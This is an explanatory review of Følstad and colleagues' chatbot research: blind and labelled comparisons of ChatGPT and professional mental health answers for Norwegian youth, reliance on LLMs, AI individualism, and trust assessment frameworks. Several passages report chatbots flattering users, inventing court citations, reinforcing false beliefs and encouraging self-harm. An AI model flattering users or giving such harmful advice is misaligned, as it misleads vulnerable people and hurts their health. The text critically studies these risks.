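By 2021 Følstad was trying to organise the whole field. Følstad, Araujo and colleagues (2021), in *Future directions for chatbot research*, drew on discussions at the CONVERSATIONS workshops. About half of the 30 participants at the first workshop, in 2017, had listed the field's main problems and grouped them into topics. At the 2019 workshop, about half of the 50 participants worked in groups on one topic each, and fifteen researchers eventually wrote up the results. They chose six topics, with the next five years in mind:

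- who uses chatbots, and how this affects them and society
- how to design and evaluate the experience of using one
- the underlying technology, including how well chatbots interpret messages
- how people and chatbots can work together
- how to make chatbots useful to everyone, including groups that designers tend to overlook
- ethics and privacy

They also defined chatbots more broadly than Følstad and Brandtzæg had in 2017, explicitly including programs for entertainment and social conversation, an addition that made sense after the Replika studies.

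This way of setting an agenda favours the interests of people who already attend the workshop, but it brought together computer scientists, psychologists and communication researchers who often published separately. The agenda acknowledged that chatbot research had tended to follow industry rather than lead it. It noted that experimental systems from Google and Facebook could already converse almost like people on any subject, though the customer-service chatbots of the time still matched messages to intents. ChatGPT came out thirteen months after the agenda. LLMs soon solved much of the problem of interpreting messages, while the questions about users, society and ethics became more urgent.

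## Large language models, reliance and trustworthy AI

When ChatGPT appeared, Følstad and his colleagues first asked users about their experience and why they used it, much as they had with earlier chatbots. Skjuve was first author of the survey of early users' motives, which is now mostly of historical interest. More recently, the researchers have studied whether young people prefer a chatbot's advice to a professional's, and when people come to depend too much on an LLM.

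### Mental health advice from ChatGPT and from professionals

*ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026), a study led by Skjuve, compared ChatGPT with ung.no, a website where people aged 13 to 20 can ask questions anonymously. The Norwegian government funds the site, which receives over 100,000 questions a year. Health professionals answer them within one to five days. ChatGPT answers in seconds, so it matters what young people think of its answers.

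The researchers chose 36 real questions about mental health from the site. They left out questions about eating disorders, sexual abuse and suicidal thoughts to protect the young participants. In May 2023 they put each question to ChatGPT, using GPT-4, with no further instructions. They removed phrases that revealed the author, including ChatGPT's reminders that it was an AI and could not make a diagnosis. This allowed a blind comparison but also removed warnings that real users would have seen.

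The participants were 123 pupils aged 16 to 20 from six Norwegian high schools and 31 professionals who worked for ung.no. Each participant read two questions and, for each question, one answer from ChatGPT and one from a professional. They rated every answer from 1 to 7 for validation (whether it acknowledged the person's feelings), relevance, clarity and utility. They also chose which answers to recommend and explained why.

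The pupils rated ChatGPT significantly higher on relevance and utility. It also averaged higher on validation and clarity, but those differences were not significant after correction for four comparisons. In their recommendations, 52 percent of pupils favoured ChatGPT, 19 percent favoured the professionals, and the rest had no overall preference.

Pupils liked practical advice most. In their written comments, 43 percent praised only ChatGPT for this, and 5 percent praised only the professionals. The professionals did badly here because Norwegian rules generally stop them from giving individual healthcare recommendations on the site. ChatGPT had no such restriction, so pupils may have preferred the kind of answer that the professionals were not allowed to write.

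The professionals' ratings showed no significant preference, but their comments were more critical than the pupils'. Twenty-three percent found a ChatGPT answer too factual and 13 percent objected to how it dealt with diagnoses, compared with 9 and 2 percent of pupils. Their recommendations, 42 percent for ChatGPT and 35 percent for the professionals, are hard to interpret because they represent only about 13 and 11 people. They also worked for ung.no and may have recognised its style, which would have made the test less blind for them than for the pupils.

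### What changes when readers know the author

In *AI Aversion?*, Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2026) then tested the effect of telling people who had written the answers, in an experiment with 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21. Brandtzaeg led the study, and Følstad contributed to the design and the statistical analysis. The researchers used the same 36 questions and the answers from May 2023, but randomly assigned participants to see the answers with or without the labels "health professional" and "ChatGPT (conversational robot/chatbot)".

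The table compares the recommendations in the two studies.

| Readers | Knew the author? | Favoured ChatGPT | Favoured professionals | No overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 pupils | no | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| 31 professionals | no | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 224 young people | no | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| 216 young people | yes | 24% | 46% | 31% |

Participants who saw the answers without labels rated ChatGPT higher on all four qualities. Those who saw labels rated the professionals higher on validation, and the differences on the other three qualities were not significant. Both groups still gave both kinds of answer average ratings above 5 out of 7, so the labels did not make participants think ChatGPT's answers were bad.

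Brandtzaeg and colleagues attributed the change to a mixture of "AI aversion", a reluctance to accept output from AI even when it is good, and "human favouritism", a tendency to overvalue what people produce. The experiment cannot separate the two, because everyone in the labelled group saw both labels. It also does not show that the preference was a bias. The label "health professional" identified the author as human and as someone with relevant training, and such training is a good reason to give an answer more weight. Nearly a quarter of the labelled group mentioned professional authorship as a point in an answer's favour.

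The researchers noted that AI aversion could help people avoid depending too much on a chatbot. In both papers, they recommended hybrid services, in which professionals and LLMs work together. For instance, a professional could use ChatGPT to help write a clearer answer, then check it. This seems a sensible use of the results, but neither study tested such a service.

### Preferred advice can still be wrong

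Neither study checked whether the answers were correct. According to SINTEF's *Mental health study*, none of the professionals reported an error, but the researchers had not asked them to look for any. Readers can also find wrong advice clear, relevant and kind, especially when they don't know the answer themselves.

Felholt (2026) reported in *Helseråd fra KI bør du ikke stole på, ifølge ny studie* ("You shouldn't trust health advice from AI, according to a new study") that researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain judged half of the chatbot answers they examined to be problematic. Some answers were misleading or potentially harmful, while others were unclear, incomplete or unsupported. The researchers rated 22 percent of ChatGPT's answers highly problematic, and no chatbot supplied correct references. The answers concerned illness and health in general, so the percentages may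 not apply to the everyday worries that young people bring to ung.no.

The topics that Skjuve and her colleagues left out are probably the most dangerous. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) described an analysis of thousands of patient records, including cases where chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or made eating disorders worse. Such records can show that harm occurs, but not how often among all users.

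Users' satisfaction is an especially poor guide if chatbots flatter them. RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 (AJMC, 2026). Its researchers warned that users may have found chatbots' mental health advice helpful because the chatbots flattered them, not because the advice was good (HealthDay, *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots*, 2026).

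The Norwegian studies are therefore good evidence about what young people like in a written answer. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and newer ones may give better advice or just more persuasive advice. To find out which, researchers would need clinicians to check the answers for errors as well as young people to rate them.

### Beneficial assistance and undue reliance

Følstad and his colleagues examined everyday use more broadly in *Large language models in daily life* (2026), a questionnaire study with 223 participants. The paper is on the SINTEF publication lists of Følstad, Skjuve, Anna G. Larsen and Ophelia Prillard, but the lists do not show who led it.

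Participants said LLMs made them more productive and creative, helped them learn, improved their work and took over some of their mental effort. But some doubted themselves, felt guilty or had less confidence in their own skills, and some worried that LLMs made them less efficient. Many considered LLMs useful but not necessary, and deliberately limited how they used them so they would keep their skills and independence.

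The researchers interpreted these answers using self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence and relatedness (closeness to others). An LLM can support or undermine the same need, depending on how it is used. For example, a person may become more competent by asking it to explain a statistical test, but may forget how to do the tests if it does all of them.

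*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a questionnaire study of young adults, applied the same theory and also found that people connected dependence on chatbots with a loss of ability. An American survey, reported in Imagining the Digital Future's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models*, gives a better sense than either study of how common such worries are. Among LLM users, 54 percent said LLMs had improved their productivity, but 33 percent felt they were becoming too dependent on them for answers, and 23 percent said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on them.

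Feeling too dependent on an LLM is different from being too dependent on it. Undue reliance means depending on a system more than its quality or the user's own interests justify. A student who feels guilty about having ChatGPT format a bibliography may be relying on it reasonably. Another who copies false claims into an essay and feels fine is relying on it too much, but would not report a problem. Questionnaires probably miss many people like the second student. Researchers could find them by giving people tasks where the LLM is sometimes wrong and recording when they follow it.

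Dependence on LLMs can also be emotional. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) distinguishes instrumental dependence, in which people need an LLM for tasks they could once do alone, from relational dependence, in which they tend to put interaction with an LLM first. Følstad and Skjuve co-authored "Beyond utility: Relational conflicts in human–AI relationships". SINTEF lists the paper without findings or an order of authors, so the listing shows where their interests are heading but adds no evidence yet.

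Other researchers have described such conflicts in *Minion* (2024), which reports that as people's relationships with AI companions deepen, they can have emotionally charged disagreements, not merely technical ones. Earlier conflicts between people and machines often arose because the machine had failed at a task. Better accuracy would help with those, but not necessarily with the hurt someone feels because of a companion.

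### AI individualism

Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad's broader thesis of AI individualism extends "networked individualism", an idea from the early 2000s that the internet and mobile phones let people build personal social networks beyond their family, friends and neighbours. Those networks still consisted of people, but the three researchers argue that an AI system can take on some of the roles people used to have, such as adviser, collaborator or confidant.

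Brandtzaeg is first author of the 2025 book chapter that sets out the thesis and of a 2026 article on it. He told Lisbet Jaere, who reported his views in *We All Become Partners with AI, Whether We Want to or Not*, that he expects people to gain autonomy because they depend less on those around them, but that ties within communities may weaken. He also warned of "model power", the Norwegian sociologist Stein Bråten's idea that whoever has an influential model of reality has power over people who have no equally strong model of their own. Brandtzaeg thinks a few American companies could acquire this power through chatbots that people experience as dialogue partners.

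The evidence includes written answers from 166 high school pupils. One pupil said that ChatGPT helped with problems and that they could open up to it and get comfort and good advice. Skjuve has also interviewed 50 people who have close relationships with Replika and experienced those relationships as real, according to Forskning.no's *For noen blir KI en bestevenn eller kjæreste. Forskere advarer* (2026) ("For some, AI becomes a best friend or partner. Researchers warn"). These answers show that AI can meet emotional needs for some people, but not that they now turn to other people less.

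Brandtzaeg also cited the blind test of mental health advice as a sign of how powerful the technology is, but the test is weak support for AI individualism. The pupils did not know that a machine had written one of the two texts they compared, so they were not choosing a machine over a person. When young people in the later experiment did know, more of them favoured the professional. In both studies, the alternative to the machine was a stranger on a website rather than a friend or parent.

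The main doubt is whether AI replaces other people or mostly fills time people would have spent alone. Loughborough University's *AI in everyday life* reports that Iliana Depounti and Simone Natale found that chatbots often fill "quiet spaces" during illness, isolation or routine moments, and do not replace human relationships.

But a chatbot could weaken relationships without replacing them. *Why agreeable AI could weaken human connection*, published in Pearls and Irritations, cites an experiment in which a single interaction with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with other people. If this carries over to daily life, someone could talk to friends as often as before but get on with them less well.

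AI individualism is therefore a plausible prediction, but the word "increasingly" in the thesis needs stronger evidence. The best test would follow people for several years and record whom they ask for help, how often they see others and how much they use AI. Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2026) propose "hybrid social design" in *AI Individualism*, meaning that designers should combine human and AI relationships in socially responsible ways. That would be worth doing even if the thesis is only partly right.

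### Matching trust to trustworthiness

In his November 2024 lecture, Følstad distinguished trust, which is "in the eye of the beholder", from trustworthiness, which is a characteristic of the AI system. People benefit from AI when their trust matches how trustworthy the system is.

Trust can therefore be too high or too low. Følstad's example of too much trust was a news story about a lawyer who filed a brief in a New York court citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Someone who ignores an accurate warning because it comes from a computer trusts it too little. On this view, a company shouldn't simply try to make people trust its AI more, since people should place little trust in a poor system.

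Matching trust to a system's reliability is hard because the same system can be good at one thing and bad at another. For example, a medical AI might be right 95 percent of the time for adults but only 60 percent for children. If most patients are adults, a doctor who goes by its overall accuracy will trust it far too much for children, so the doctor also needs to know in which cases it is reliable.

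Følstad broke trustworthiness down into "detectable" characteristics that people can assess, such as accuracy, transparency, fairness and privacy. The many ethical guidelines and lists of characteristics only partly overlap. He argued that the right balance depends on the setting, so people assessing a system have to work out which characteristics matter there.

### How THEMIS 5.0 assesses a system

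THEMIS 5.0 turns this idea into a procedure. Følstad's lecture described an assessment of the AI system together with its operator and surroundings, which involves roughly these steps:

1. Users and experts in the field identify the characteristics that matter for this system. In a port, they might care most about how well it predicts when ships will arrive.
2. The assessors examine the system from three perspectives: technical (such as accuracy and robustness), ethical and legal (such as fairness), and business (such as the effect of its decisions).
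3. They use a store of knowledge about trust to calculate a level of trust for the system, and explain the assessment to users and experts.
4. They model the risks and look for improvements, taking account of what different groups of users prefer.

The assessors can then repeat the procedure to see whether a change helped. The first step continues Følstad's earlier work with domain experts. In the mental health study, professionals objected to ChatGPT's diagnoses much more often than pupils did, which is a reason to involve experts as well as users.

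The last step is risky because users may prefer something that makes a system less trustworthy. If young people like confident, specific advice, a developer could please them by removing warnings they need. Assessors should therefore set minimum standards for accuracy and safety before they consider preferences. Følstad's lecture gave no results from the three settings where the partners planned to try the procedure.

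### FAITH and the wastewater plant

FAITH has a similar aim but covers the whole life of an AI system and has seven pilots in different fields. SINTEF's pilot is at Veas, Norway's largest wastewater treatment facility. The models there predict how well the plant will remove nitrogen, which can damage the Oslo Fjord.

SINTEF's *FAITH* explains that the researchers train the models on past and live data from the plant. At first, the predictions are meant to help operators and engineers monitor and improve the process. The researchers plan to run controlled field trials once the models are mature enough. In these trials, the AI will help adjust the treatment automatically under human oversight.

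By June 2025 the project had released the first version of its assessment framework, with more than 50 measures and indicators, according to *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans towards the optimization of trustworthiness* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The partners had also built several tools. TrustGuard tracks a system's trust indicators and risks, TrustSense assesses how prepared the teams behind it are, and a hub of "passports" documents models and data so that others can trace their origins. They had tried out the method in workshops and dry runs, and all seven pilots had started.

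These results don't yet show that the method works. Neither SINTEF nor CORDIS gives figures for the accuracy of the Veas models, the amount of nitrogen removed or the operators' trust. Veas is a good place to get such figures, because engineers can compare a prediction with what they later measure in the water. They could also test whether operators' trust matches the models' trustworthiness by checking whether operators follow the good predictions and override the bad ones.

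### Do fluency and social cues matter more?

Følstad's approach will help users only if their trust responds to the qualities he wants to assess. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that trust often doesn't. They say people trust chatbots because of fluent language, human-like social cues, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use. Transparency may even reduce trust, since it reveals errors and uses of personal data that people would otherwise not think about. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson for the company that runs it.

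This argument draws on earlier research, not a new experiment, but some of the Norwegian results support it. Pupils seemed to take detail in an answer as a sign that the author cared, and Skjuve and colleagues warned that this could lead to misplaced trust. Disclosing that ChatGPT had written an answer also made people less likely to recommend it, as Gulati and Oliver would expect.

Yet the same experiment shows that fluency isn't the only influence on people's preferences, because the labels changed those preferences while the answers stayed equally fluent. Since nobody had checked the answers, measuring trust alone cannot show whether the labels brought readers' trust closer to what the answers deserved or further from it.

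The evidence on social cues is mixed too. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reported that people who watched a short video presenting LLMs as companions attributed more mental capacities to them, such as having intentions, than people who saw them presented as tools or machines. A follow-up with 604 people confirmed this, but the effects on how much people relied on an LLM's answers were less straightforward, so people who think of an LLM as more human evidently don't always rely on it more.

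Gulati and Oliver make much the same distinction as Følstad, and their argument doesn't refute it. By his standard, transparency has worked if it makes people trust a bad chatbot less. Their objection is more serious for the methods of THEMIS 5.0 and FAITH. A company could assess its chatbot carefully and make it more accurate, but users might trust it no more than a less accurate, equally charming rival.

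How much this matters depends on the setting. Gulati and Oliver accept that industrial operators learn how far to trust a system through training, set procedures and experience of its performance. That describes Veas well, so Følstad's approach has a good chance of working there. A teenager who asks ChatGPT about anxiety has no such training and may never find out whether the advice was good. To see if assessments help such users, researchers could vary a chatbot's accuracy and warmth separately, show the assessment to only some users, and measure how often each group follows wrong advice.
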